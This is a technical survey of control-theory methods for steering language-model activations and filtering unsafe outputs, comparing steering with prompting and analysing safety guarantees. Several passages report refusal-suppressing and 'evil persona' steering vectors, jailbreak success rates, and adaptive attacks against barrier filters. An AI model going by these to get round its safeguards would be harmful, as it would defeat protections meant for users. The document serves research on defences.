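Skifstad and colleagues use the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared inputs. LQR requires a linear model, so they linearize each layer using its Jacobian A(k), computed once at the average activation of examples with the desired property. They steer at every layer, but only at the last token position.

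The target at each layer is called the *setpoint*. Let μ be the length of the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of texts, and let v be that difference scaled to length 1. The feature strength of an activation z is v·z, and the setpoint is λμ, where the user chooses λ. Multiplying by μ adapts the target to layers with longer or shorter activations.

The controller works out its gains from the last layer backwards, using the *Riccati recursion*. With a single coordinate, Q as the weight on deviations and R as the weight on inputs, the recursion is

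K(k) = S(k+1)·A(k) / (S(k+1) + R)

S(k) = Q + A(k)²·S(k+1)·R / (S(k+1) + R).

S(k) is the total future penalty for one squared unit of deviation at layer k if the controller acts optimally from there on. K(k) is the resulting gain, the size of the correction per unit of deviation.

For example, let A, Q and R all be 1, let S be 1 at the end, and let the controller make three corrections. The last gain is 1/2, which makes the preceding S equal to 1.5. The gain before that is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and the first is 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. A deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.38, then 0.15, then 0.08. If the last of the three layers instead doubles any deviation, the middle gain rises from 0.6 to 0.75, because the controller's gains take into account how later layers will amplify whatever deviation remains, which PID Steering does not forecast.

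In the full model, K(k) is a matrix, and the feedback law is

u(k) = (λμ − v·z)·K(k)v.

The number in brackets is the gap between the setpoint and the feature strength of the text in progress. If the setpoint is 4, the model adds 3·K(k)v to an activation with feature strength 1, and nothing to one that is already at 4. This is feedback because the model recalculates the correction from the actual text at every layer and for every new token. The gains stay the same throughout, so each correction only requires measuring z and doing a few multiplications.

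### A bound for a different controller

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on the deviation from the average path. Write Φ(k,i) for the product of the matrices A − K from layer i to layer k−1. The deviation δ then satisfies

‖δ(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖·‖δ(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖·(‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)‖δ(i)‖²),

with the sum over all layers i before k. Here ε(i) measures how far the averages are from being a path that the model could follow by itself, and L(i) measures how sharply the layer curves. If A − K halves every deviation, ε is 0.1 and the curvature is negligible, a starting deviation of 1 is at most 0.125 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.3 three layers later.

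However, this theorem assumes that the controller feeds back the whole deviation, while Activation-LQR feeds back only its component along v. Suppose A is the identity matrix, K = A/2, and v = (1, 0). The theorem's controller halves both coordinates of the deviation at each layer. Activation-LQR halves the first and leaves the second unchanged, so A − K does not describe how the deviation changes under Activation-LQR.

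The version that Skifstad and colleagues use is more sensible, because texts differ mostly in directions other than v, and a controller that removed the whole deviation would push every text towards the same average activation. But the bound then gives no guarantee for the method used in the experiments. The numerical check on Gemma-2-2B, in which ten runs stayed within the bound, also tracked the whole deviation.

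### How similar the Jacobians are

Fixed gains can be reused only if a layer responds to a given change in activations in nearly the same way whatever the text. To test this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each at a different activation. They compared the Jacobians in pairs, scoring from 0 to 1 how well their strongest output directions agreed. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle ones. For prompts on a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Results were similar in three other models.

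These similarity scores are high for early and late layers but only moderate for middle layers. The score also ignores input directions. Two matrices would score 1 if one sent only the first input coordinate to the first output and the other sent only the second input coordinate there, even though changing the first coordinate would affect the output of only one of them. High similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that gains computed at one activation suit another.

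A more direct test applies the fixed gains to unfamiliar text. When the controller started from a Japanese text and had to follow the average path of prompts about computer code, the theoretical bound became looser, but the actual tracking error remained stable.

### Toxicity, truthfulness and stories about dogs

Skifstad and colleagues tested Activation-LQR on eight open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. To separate the effect of the setpoint from that of the optimal gains, they built S-PID, a PID controller that measures the current activation and uses the same setpoint. The table shows the share of toxic continuations in five rounds of 1,000 prompts. The last column gives the output's perplexity under another model, Mistral 7B. An increase suggests less natural text.

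| Model | Unsteered | PID-AcT | S-PID | Activation-LQR | Perplexity, unsteered and with Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95, 12.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.34% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 8.96, 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74, 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30, 9.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | not tested | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.65, 7.89 |

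Activation-LQR left the fewest toxic continuations of any method tested in four of these models. In Qwen-2.5-3B, Mean-AcT did better, with 0.04% at a similar perplexity of 22.99. The paper reports a 30- to more than 50-fold reduction, but toxicity fell 17- to 43-fold in the models in its main results, and only fivefold in the 70B model. The ratios are also imprecise, since 0.12% is just six continuations out of 5,000. Fluency fell considerably in the small models, especially Qwen-2.5-3B, and slightly in the large ones. MMLU accuracy changed by at most about one point in the four smaller models. The steering also worked on a different collection of toxic comments, reducing the rate for Llama-3-8B from 7.18% to 0.24%.

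Making answers more truthful had a clearer downside. The benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well with truthful but uninformative answers.

| Model | Unsteered | Best rival | Activation-LQR | MMLU, unsteered and with Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
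| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 63.5 (ODESteer) | 67.8 | 51.9, 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.0 (S-PID) | 63.6 | 64.7, 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 71.6 (ODESteer) | 76.3 | 78.8, 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 78.5 (S-PID) | 84.7 | 82.8, 75.4 |

The two Qwen models' general-knowledge scores fell by more than seven points. ODESteer, a rival method based on differential equations, achieved most of the improvement on Qwen-2.5-14B while losing less than one point. Skifstad and colleagues took their truthful and untruthful examples from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which contains the same questions as the version they tested on, so the steering direction may partly reflect the answers to the test. The comparison with PID-AcT is unreliable here because the paper prints identical scores for it on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, probably through a copying error.

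In the concept experiments, models continued "Once upon a time" 500 times per setting, and a language model judged whether each story contained the concept. When the controller steered towards football and churches at once, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories about football from 14% to 90% and the share about churches from 2% to 62%. The published samples also show a side effect that this count doesn't capture, as one steered story about a dog turns into a description of dogs' coats after two sentences.

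Activation-LQR needs modest resources once the gains have been computed. With the controller, Llama-3-8B generated 34 tokens per second instead of 47 and needed about 2 gigabytes of memory on top of the usual 9.6. Computing the Jacobians beforehand typically adds about 30% to the model's memory use with a memory-efficient method, and considerably more with the direct one.

### When every activation is within reach

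Activation-LQR can add any vector to the activation, so B is the identity matrix in its linear model. This unrestricted steering makes every activation reachable in one step, so the rank test succeeds for any model, even one whose layers output only zeros.

Full access also removes the numerical problem found in the brain studies. When B is the identity, the Gramian is the identity plus positive semidefinite terms, so all its eigenvalues are at least 1. In the linear model, reaching a target therefore never requires more energy than the squared distance between the target and where the activation would end up without control. This bound is also the same for every model.

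The trivial result applies only to the vector at one position in the text, and it describes what the operator is allowed to do rather than what the controller does. At each layer, Activation-LQR pushes only along the direction K(k)v. Like Nettasinghe and Joseph's schedules, it sets one number per layer, but it does so after measuring the activation.

Controllers thus differ in the damage they do on the way to the target, which control energy measures poorly. If R is a multiple of the identity matrix, a push that ruins the grammar adds as much control energy as a harmless one of the same length. The sum that the controller minimizes includes neither perplexity nor MMLU accuracy.

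Controllers' side effects are only comparable at settings that reduce toxicity by similar amounts, and the same λ steers much more strongly under S-PID than under Activation-LQR. On a set of highly toxic prompts, Llama-3-8B produced toxic text 39.7% of the time without steering. At λ = 2, Activation-LQR reduced this to 3.7%, with 17% of the words in its output distinct. S-PID reduced it to 0.3% at the same λ, but its output was incoherent and only 4% of its words were distinct. At λ = 1, S-PID left 2.7% of the output toxic with 19% distinct words, slightly better on both measures than Activation-LQR at λ = 2. In Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, both controllers lowered toxicity to 0.04% on the standard prompts, but perplexity rose from 8.9 to 192 with S-PID and only to 11.9 with Activation-LQR.

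## Whether prompts can reproduce what activation steering does

Activation-LQR can add any vector to a model's activations, but someone typing into a chat window can only choose text. Researchers who remove a model's refusals with a steering vector often take their success as evidence that its safety training is brittle. For a closed chatbot, this brittleness matters only if some prompt can have the same effect. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steering vector. Exact equality is a strict standard, however, and other experiments have found prompts that closely imitate a vector's effect on behaviour.

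### Why a steered activation misses every prompt

A context window holds only finitely many prompts, so the activations that prompts can produce at a given layer are isolated points in a continuous space. Let rᵢ be the activation at position i of a text. If steering adds λv at that layer, the activation becomes rᵢ + λv. This equals the activation r′ₖ at position k of another prompt only if

λv = r′ₖ − rᵢ.

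There are only countably many such differences, even without a limit on prompt length. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has probability zero of matching one.

In practice, people compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors are not random. Suppose that prompts can reach only points with whole-number coordinates. If two positive examples have activations (4, 1) and (1, 2), and two negative ones have (0, 0) and (1, 1), the difference between the averages is (2, 1). Adding this vector to any reachable point gives another whole-number point, which some prompt may well reach. Mishra and colleagues adapt the proof that language models are injective to show, in their second theorem, that such coincidences have probability zero when the initial weights are random. The theorem requires at least two examples in each set, because with only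 one in each, adding the vector to the negative example's activation gives exactly the positive example's activation.

The third theorem covers a vector v* chosen to force a match at one position. For the match to continue at the next token, the activations of both texts would have to change by the same amount:

r′ₖ₊₁ − r′ₖ = rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ.

This almost surely fails, so the steered text departs from the other prompt one token later. The argument depends on using the same vector at every position. An operator who may choose a new vector for each token can add the difference each time and follow the other prompt throughout.

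Like the injectivity result, the theorems assume exact arithmetic, analytic activation functions such as GELU, and random initial weights. The proof also assumes that each position has its own additive vector, as in GPT-2. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models encode position differently, so the proof as written does not cover them.

For averaged vectors, Mishra and colleagues also assume that no token position holds the same token in every example of a set. They state that all practical example sets meet this condition, but chat templates violate it by adding the same tokens to every message. This problem looks fixable, since the assumption is mainly meant to exclude sets in which all positive examples end in one token and all negative examples end in another.

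### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an evil persona, with ten test prompts for each.

First they ran SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, with a distance near zero for the correct token. On steered activations, it failed at the first token in every case because no token in the vocabulary came close. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. A Llama model with weights rounded to four bits gave similar results, although the theorems don't cover rounding.

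SIPIT assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. In the second test, Mishra and colleagues therefore placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama refused less often, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly or stayed about the same.

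The two tests show that distance between activations predicts behaviour poorly. The prompt whose activations were nearest to the steered ones did not reproduce the steered behaviour, while a more distant prompt partly did. Some of the extra distance may be unrelated to refusal, because a long prefix changes the activations in many other ways.

### What would count as close enough

Prompts also fail the standard of exact equality when compared with each other. Different prompts almost surely lead to different activations, so "Answer in German" cannot exactly reproduce the internal effect of "Please answer in German". Even the same prompt can produce slightly different activations when it is processed together with other inputs. Mishra and colleagues therefore accepted near matches in their search.

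A countable set can miss a target and still contain points extremely close to it. No fraction equals π, for example, but 355/113 differs from it by less than one millionth. Having a prompt within R/100 of every point in a ball of radius R in 2,048 dimensions requires at least 100²⁰⁴⁸, or 10⁴⁰⁹⁶, prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more than that at a length of 820 tokens. The number of prompts therefore does not rule out close approximations, but it doesn't show that real prompts are spread evenly enough to provide them. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

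Measurements suggest that effective steering vectors can push activations far outside their ordinary range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied a Qwen model that put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model that translated English into Spanish. They compared prompts containing correct examples with prompts in which the answers were shuffled. The effective steering vector was 77 times as long as the median activation change between the two kinds of prompt in the Qwen model, and 26 times as long in the Llama model. When scaled down to the size of that change, the vectors had little effect. This is better evidence than the theorem that steering and prompting differ, although it covers only two tasks, chosen because steering worked well on them.

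The difference can extend to outputs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) traced how a model's output probabilities change as steering gets stronger. It reports that steering along a straight line led to output distributions far from those of the unsteered model, while following the curved surface on which natural activations lie kept the outputs close to natural ones.

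For most purposes, the comparison should be between replies rather than activations. Let S(x) be the distribution of replies to a text x under steering, and P(p, x) the distribution when someone adds the prompt p instead. One could say that p imitates the vector to within δ if, on average over texts x,

TV(P(p, x), S(x)) ≤ δ.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of replies. If it is at most 0.05, the average of any score between 0 and 1 also differs by at most 0.05. A weaker definition compares only one score, such as the share of replies in German. It would allow the prompt and the vector to produce completely different German texts.

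Either definition should limit the prompt's length and fix p before anyone chooses the texts, because otherwise the prompt can contain the answer. Mishra and colleagues showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered reply and told it to copy the text. The model could copy it word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

### Prompts that imitate a vector

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched directly for text that has the effect of a steering vector. The vector came from the difference between German and English question-and-answer pairs. Akar added it at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, recorded the resulting activations in four layers, and then searched for a 20-token suffix that brought the unsteered activations as close as possible to the recorded ones.

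On Gemma-2-2B, the vector led to German replies for 90% of 30 English prompts, and the suffixes did so for 86.7%, a difference of one prompt. The suffixes reached 96.7% on two Qwen3 models and 100% on Llama-3.2-3B. They only approximated the target activations, so the results are compatible with the theorems.

Akar had optimized a separate suffix for each prompt. A single suffix trained on 20 prompts also succeeded on 73.3% of 30 new prompts for Gemma, 80% for Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% for Llama. This meets the requirement that the prompt be fixed in advance, at least for the weaker definition based on one score.

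German is an easy case because a user can ask for it. Akar also tried to imitate a vector that suppresses refusals, but the results were weaker and more mixed. A suffix could match the target activations closely and still fail to change the behaviour. The vector also acted only on the template tokens, while Mishra and colleagues applied theirs at every position, which is harder for a prompt to imitate.

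Activation steering can also imitate prompts. Akar averaged the activation changes caused by the Gemma suffixes and used the result as a steering vector. At double strength, the vector produced German replies for 80% of the prompts.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that changing one existing token's activation can exactly reproduce an added prompt token's effect on one attention head's output. Suppose the existing token has an attention weight of 1 and a value of 0, while the prompt token has a weight of 3 and a value of 4. Together they have a weight of 4 and a weighted average value of 3. If steering gives the existing token this weight and value, the head's output is the same as with the prompt token. This requires a direction that changes the token's attention weight without changing its value.

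The match is exact only for some queries. If a later position gives each of the two tokens a weight of 1, their average value is 2, but the steered token still supplies 3. Zhu and Zhu show that the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact. The result does not contradict non-surjectivity, because only what the head reads from the context has to match, and the steered token's activation need not match that of any prompt.

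A prompt's effect on a whole model varies more from token to token than a fixed vector's does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompts change the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They therefore trained a rule that computes the strength from the current activation a:

a + α · max(0, w·a + b) · z.

Here z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b determine where to steer. In control theory, this kind of steering is feedback. The table compares the all-layer version, which is trained to match prompted activations, with a prompt and with steering based on a difference of averages.

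| Task and model | Prompt | Difference of averages | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| personality traits, Llama-3.2-3B (0 to 100) | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| personality traits, Qwen2.5-7B (0 to 100) | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |
| format instructions, Gemma-2-9B (% followed) | 85.7 | 30.8 | 71.3 |
| 500 concepts, Gemma-2-9B (0 to 2) | 1.075 | 0.322 | 1.120 |

The trait scores compare the methods when their replies are as coherent as the prompted ones. The simple vector was much weaker than the prompt on every task, so when it fails to produce a behaviour, that is not evidence that a prompt would fail too. The trained rule did slightly better than the prompt on traits and concepts but worse on formats, some of which need a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single direction cannot convey.

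To judge how closely steering matched prompting, Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the difference between steered and prompted activations as a share of the change the prompt had caused. For comparison, they did the same for two differently worded prompts with the same purpose. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the trained rule's activations were closer to the prompted ones from the tenth layer onwards than the equivalent prompts' activations were to each other. Vectors added at a single layer left the activations at that layer further from the prompted ones than no steering would have, but the activations came closer in later layers. A mismatch at the steered layer, which Mishra and colleagues' theorems establish, can therefore shrink before the model produces its output.

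A fixed vector has the same limit when only the instruction changes. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) fitted maps for six models from the activations under one instruction to those under another. Adding a constant vector made the answers more like those under the second instruction, but only an affine map, which can also mix coordinates, nearly recovered how that instruction arranges the inputs.

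Neither prompting nor activation steering is stronger for every behaviour. Zhu and Zhu compared them on four models and five tasks. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box, while steering was stronger for safety and for giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers anyway, which makes an instruction to use a box easier to follow than an instruction not to.

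### Naming the input channel

Any claim that a model is steerable must therefore specify the input channel, because success through one channel is not evidence about another. Mishra and colleagues' clearest example is a version of Llama-3-8B trained to keep its safeguards even when its activations are disturbed. A text-based attack that controls how the reply begins succeeded on 0% of 572 harmful requests, while a steering vector succeeded on 91%. On the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the rates were 92.8% and 99.0%. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase. In Akar's experiments, this measure gave about twice the success rate of a stricter classifier, but a difference of that size cannot explain the gap between 0% and 91%.

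Prompts can take several forms, including vectors that need not match real tokens. When Akar replaced the 20 suffix tokens with freely chosen vectors, the share of German replies from Gemma-2-2B rose from 53.3% to 96.7% at the lower steering strength. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token then reduced the share to zero.

For robots, the inputs may be continuous, so the counting argument no longer applies. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for a common type of transformer-based robot controller, almost any sequence of actions has some sequence of observations that leads to it, provided the observations can be arbitrary vectors. Real sensors produce only some of those vectors, so the theorem does not show that an attacker could cause every action by changing what the robot sees.

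## Keeping a model out of unsafe states despite disturbances

For safety, it is often more useful to analyze reachability in reverse, by finding the states from which the system will enter a given unsafe set unless someone intervenes.

Suppose a wall stands at position 10 on the cart's track, and the brake can reduce the velocity by at most 1 per step. A cart with velocity 3 rolls another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units before it stops. It stops at 9 if the operator brakes at position 3, but hits the wall if the operator waits until position 4.

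The *backward reachable tube* of an unsafe set contains every state from which the system enters that set at some time within a given horizon, whatever the operator does. The *backward reachable set* contains only the states from which the system is in the unsafe set at the end of the horizon. Both grow if nobody can intervene. For example, without a brake, even a cart at position 0 with velocity 1 eventually hits the wall.

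Let ℓ(x) be a score that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the wall. The *value function* is the lowest score along the best path still available:

V(x) = max over inputs of (min over times t of ℓ(x(t))).

The tube contains the states with V ≤ 0. The cart at (4, 3) is still 6 units from the wall, but V is already 0 there. A *least-restrictive filter* passes the operator's input through unchanged while V is above some threshold α, and otherwise applies the input that raises V the most.

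### Forecasting offensive replies

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply these ideas to language models with a method called BRT-Align. They measure time in tokens and use the latest token's activation at layer 20 as the state. They assume greedy decoding, so each text has only one continuation. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and ℓ is 0.5 − c.

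For each of five models, they collected replies to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm, and trained a network to predict V from the activation. The tube version uses the recursion

V(t) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(t) + γ·min(ℓ(t), V(t+1)), with γ = 0.99,

which carries the lowest later score back to earlier tokens. A simpler version uses only the score of the finished reply. If the scores along a reply are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the tube version gives the first token a value of about −0.19, and the simpler version gives it 0.1.

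Both versions learn the value *without* intervention, although the paper's definition of the tube includes intervention. A negative value therefore means that the reply will become offensive if left alone, like the cart without a brake, but intervention might still prevent this.

As a monitor for Llama2-7b, the tube version flagged 98% of the replies that ended up offensive and cleared 75% of the others. The simpler version flagged 96% and cleared 84%. If 14% of replies are offensive, as they were for this model on BeaverTails, about three in five of the tube version's alarms would be false. The tube version's first correct alarm came after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal say the warning comes 7 to 10 tokens in advance, but their table gives the alarm's position in the reply, not its distance from the offensive word.

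When V falls to the threshold, the steering filter samples vectors from a ball of radius R and adds the one with the highest predicted value. The table shows how often the tube version and two other methods turned an offensive reply into an inoffensive one. RE-Control is the value-function method described earlier, and SaP moves activations into a learned region with flat sides. The last column covers all prompts, including those that needed no steering.

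| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align | Inoffensive replies overall, unsteered and with BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% | 92.0%, 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% | 90.1%, 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% | 92.5%, 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% | 96.1%, 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% | 98.1%, 98.3% |

BRT-Align clearly outperforms the other methods here, but its overall gains are smaller than you would expect from its rescue rates. Rescuing 85% of Qwen2-1.5B's offensive replies should leave almost 99% of all replies inoffensive, but only 96.8% were. The filter may have made some harmless replies offensive, although the two columns are not strictly comparable because the overall figures come from a single training run.

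Karnik and Bansal say that their filter perturbs activations minimally, which is misleading. The filter intervenes only when V is low, but it then searches for the perturbation that gives the highest V, not the smallest one. For Qwen2-1.5B, they limited the perturbation to a radius of 100, although the longest layer-20 activation had a length of 80.

If V were exact, one push to a point with a positive value would be enough, because the greedy continuation from there would stay inoffensive. The learned V does not guarantee this, because it was trained only on unsteered activations and because picking the highest of many predictions favours vectors whose value the network overestimates.

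The same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the results, so the experiment measures how well the steered replies satisfy that classifier. On UltraSafety, a dataset of harmful instructions, the classifier rated 96% to 99.6% of replies inoffensive even without steering. The models may have refused or complied politely, which an offensiveness score doesn't distinguish. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that harms such as misinformation need other classifiers.

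### Barrier functions

Computing a tube requires a forecast of the whole reply. A *control barrier function* needs only the next step. Let h(x) be zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In discrete time, the barrier condition is

h(x(k+1)) − h(x(k)) ≥ −α·h(x(k)), with α between 0 and 1.

The next value of h must therefore be at least 1 − α times its present value. With α = 0.3, a score of 0.8 may fall to 0.56 in one step and to 0.39 in the next, but it can never become negative. With α = 1, the condition excludes only unsafe states, and with α = 0, the score may never fall. For h to be a barrier function, every safe state must have at least one available input that satisfies the condition.

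*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies this condition to individual tokens. Its filter goes through the candidates for the next token from most to least probable and computes h for the text with each one appended. It sets the probability of tokens that violate the condition to zero and stops once 30 satisfy it. The model then samples from those 30.

In the experiment, Llama 3 8B continued a sentence that tells someone they will be a good researcher and breaks off after "but". The score h was a sentiment classifier's probability for "positive" minus the larger of its probabilities for "neutral" and "negative". The filter rejected an average of 210 tokens per continuation with α = 1, 138 with α = 0.8 and 162 with α = 0.3. A lower α makes the condition stricter, but this can reduce rejections, probably because it keeps the text away from the boundary, where many tokens fail.

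If the text starts with h ≥ 0 and the filter always finds an allowed token, h stays at or above zero. This guarantee is exact, but it applies only to h. With α = 1, one continuation that passed the filter included the words "the world is too great and your work is too tiny", so the classifier must have rated this discouraging text positive.

Miyaoka and Inoue don't prove that an allowed token always exists. A text may reach a point where every continuation scores too low, just as a cart can be too close to the wall to stop. *RBCBF* combines a barrier with rollback, so generation can return to an earlier token, and treats a final violation as the result of risk that built up along the text. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) again presents the token filter as an add-on that requires no fine-tuning.

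Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply barriers to activations instead. They train small neural networks b on layer-20 activations from safe and unsafe replies. Every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening word, so the barrier partly forecasts where the reply is heading. If z(t−1) and z(t) are the activations at two successive tokens, the controller replaces the change z(t) − z(t−1) with the closest vector u that satisfies

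∇b(z(t))·u + α·b(z(t)) ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the gradient of b. For example, let the activation be a single number and b(z) = 1 − z, so that values above 1 are unsafe. If z goes from 0.8 to 1.4 and α is 0.5, the condition becomes −u − 0.2 ≥ 0. The closest change to the original 0.6 is −0.2, so the new activation is 0.6.

Several barriers b₁, …, b_K can be merged into one:

B(z) = −(1/κ)·ln(exp(−κb₁(z)) + … + exp(−κb_K(z))).

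The merged barrier B never exceeds the smallest of the individual barriers, so if B is non-negative, all of them are. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 risk categories. Qwen2-1.5B's rate of harmful replies was 22.8% without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged.

Tran and colleagues prove that the steered change satisfies the barrier condition for B, and that safety is preserved locally if the activations follow the assumed one-step model. For a curved barrier, the condition is only a linear approximation, so a large step can still end in the unsafe region. They also state that the guarantee depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended safety property, and that it is not a worst-case guarantee about the text.

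### A half-space of allowed activations

If the barrier is linear, the allowed region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, called a *half-space*. LiSeCo, originally titled *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, uses such a region at each steered layer. It works like the robot controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues, but its probe W estimates the probability of an unwanted property as σ(W·x), where σ is the logistic function. To keep this probability at or below p, Cheng and Amo Alonso add the shortest sufficient vector

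θ = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − W·x) · W / ‖W‖²

whenever the estimate is above p. For p = 10%, for example, this lowers W·x to ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2.

This guarantees that the probe's reading is within the limit at every steered layer. A lemma in the paper extends the guarantee to the text, but it assumes that the probe gives every possible activation exactly the score that the model's eventual output will receive. The later layers are non-linear, so a linear probe will rarely meet this assumption. Cheng and Amo Alonso also call it strong and rarely satisfied.

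In the experiments, the activations always landed in the chosen range, but even extreme settings did not eliminate toxic or negative text. The probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment.

In another test, the controller had to make models continue English texts in Spanish. On texts like those used in training, a language classifier assigned Gemma-2-2B's continuations an average 91% probability of being Spanish. The average fell to 61% on European Parliament proceedings and 29% on computer code. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B stayed at 89% or above on all of these texts. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. Gemma's probe was trained only on English and Spanish sentences, so its training didn't require it to distinguish Spanish from French.

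The mathematical guarantee thus holds even when the score is wrong. If the score rates a harmful text as safe, the controller doesn't intervene, or even steers towards such texts. If it rates a harmless text as unsafe, the controller changes the reply unnecessarily.

### Choosing the set of disturbances

Robust control requires safety for every disturbance w in a stated set 𝒲, so the guarantee depends on 𝒲 as well as on the controller. The value function then gives the outcome of the best inputs against the worst disturbances. Suppose gusts can add up to 0.5 to the cart's velocity at each step. In the worst case, the brake reduces the velocity by only 0.5 per step, and the stopping distance from velocity 3 grows from 6 to 10.5. If the gusts can be as strong as the brake, no cart moving towards the wall is safe.

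For language models, sampling noise is the easiest disturbance to bound, because the decoder determines which tokens can be sampled. CBF-LLM is robust to this noise because every token left after filtering satisfies the barrier condition, so h stays non-negative whichever token the model samples. BRT-Align assumes greedy decoding, so it does not provide this protection.

Rephrasing is harder to bound because no standard measure of distance between texts matches how much their meanings differ. Deleting the single word "not" reverses an instruction, while a translation can change every word without changing the meaning. Defining 𝒲 as all texts with the same meaning would require another learned classifier to decide which texts belong in it.

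Errors in the model or the score can also act as disturbances. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, show what a bound on such errors would provide. They treat depth as continuous time and steer the first token's vector to control a toxicity score on the last token. If γ is the toxicity limit, h is γ minus the score. The filter keeps h above a margin ε with a penalty such as

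log(h / (h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h approaches ε. For ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 at h = 0.5, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 2.40 at h = 0.11. From suitable starting states, h never falls below its starting value or a chosen target level, whichever is lower.

The method requires a smooth score, so the real classifier may have to be replaced with a smooth substitute. If their scores never differ by more than η, keeping the substitute's score at least ε below the limit keeps the classifier's score at least ε − η below it. With a limit of 0.5, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the classifier's toxicity score stays at or below 0.44. Singh and colleagues also calculate how large a disturbance to the control input the filter can tolerate.

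However, η must hold for every possible vector, which no finite sample can establish. η also measures the difference between two classifiers, not between a classifier and actual harm. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a small transformer and say their guarantees do not cover the behaviour of deployed language models.

A hostile user is the most difficult disturbance because they can choose w in response to the defence. Tran and colleagues trained BarrierSteer on replies to nine kinds of attack, then tested it against an adaptive attack as well, which optimizes against the defended model. The table shows attack success rates and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both without steering and with BarrierSteer.

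| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5%, 0.0% | 70%, 53% | 74.2%, 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 20% | 64.2%, 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 2% | 20.9%, 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 25% | 24.9%, 13.0% |

The test applied previously seen kinds of attack, nine in all, to new harmful requests. On three of the four models, near-perfect results against these attacks did not carry over to the adaptive attack. Gemma's result against the adaptive attack also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half, but three rival steering methods caused nearly the same drop, which suggests the cause is not specific to barriers.

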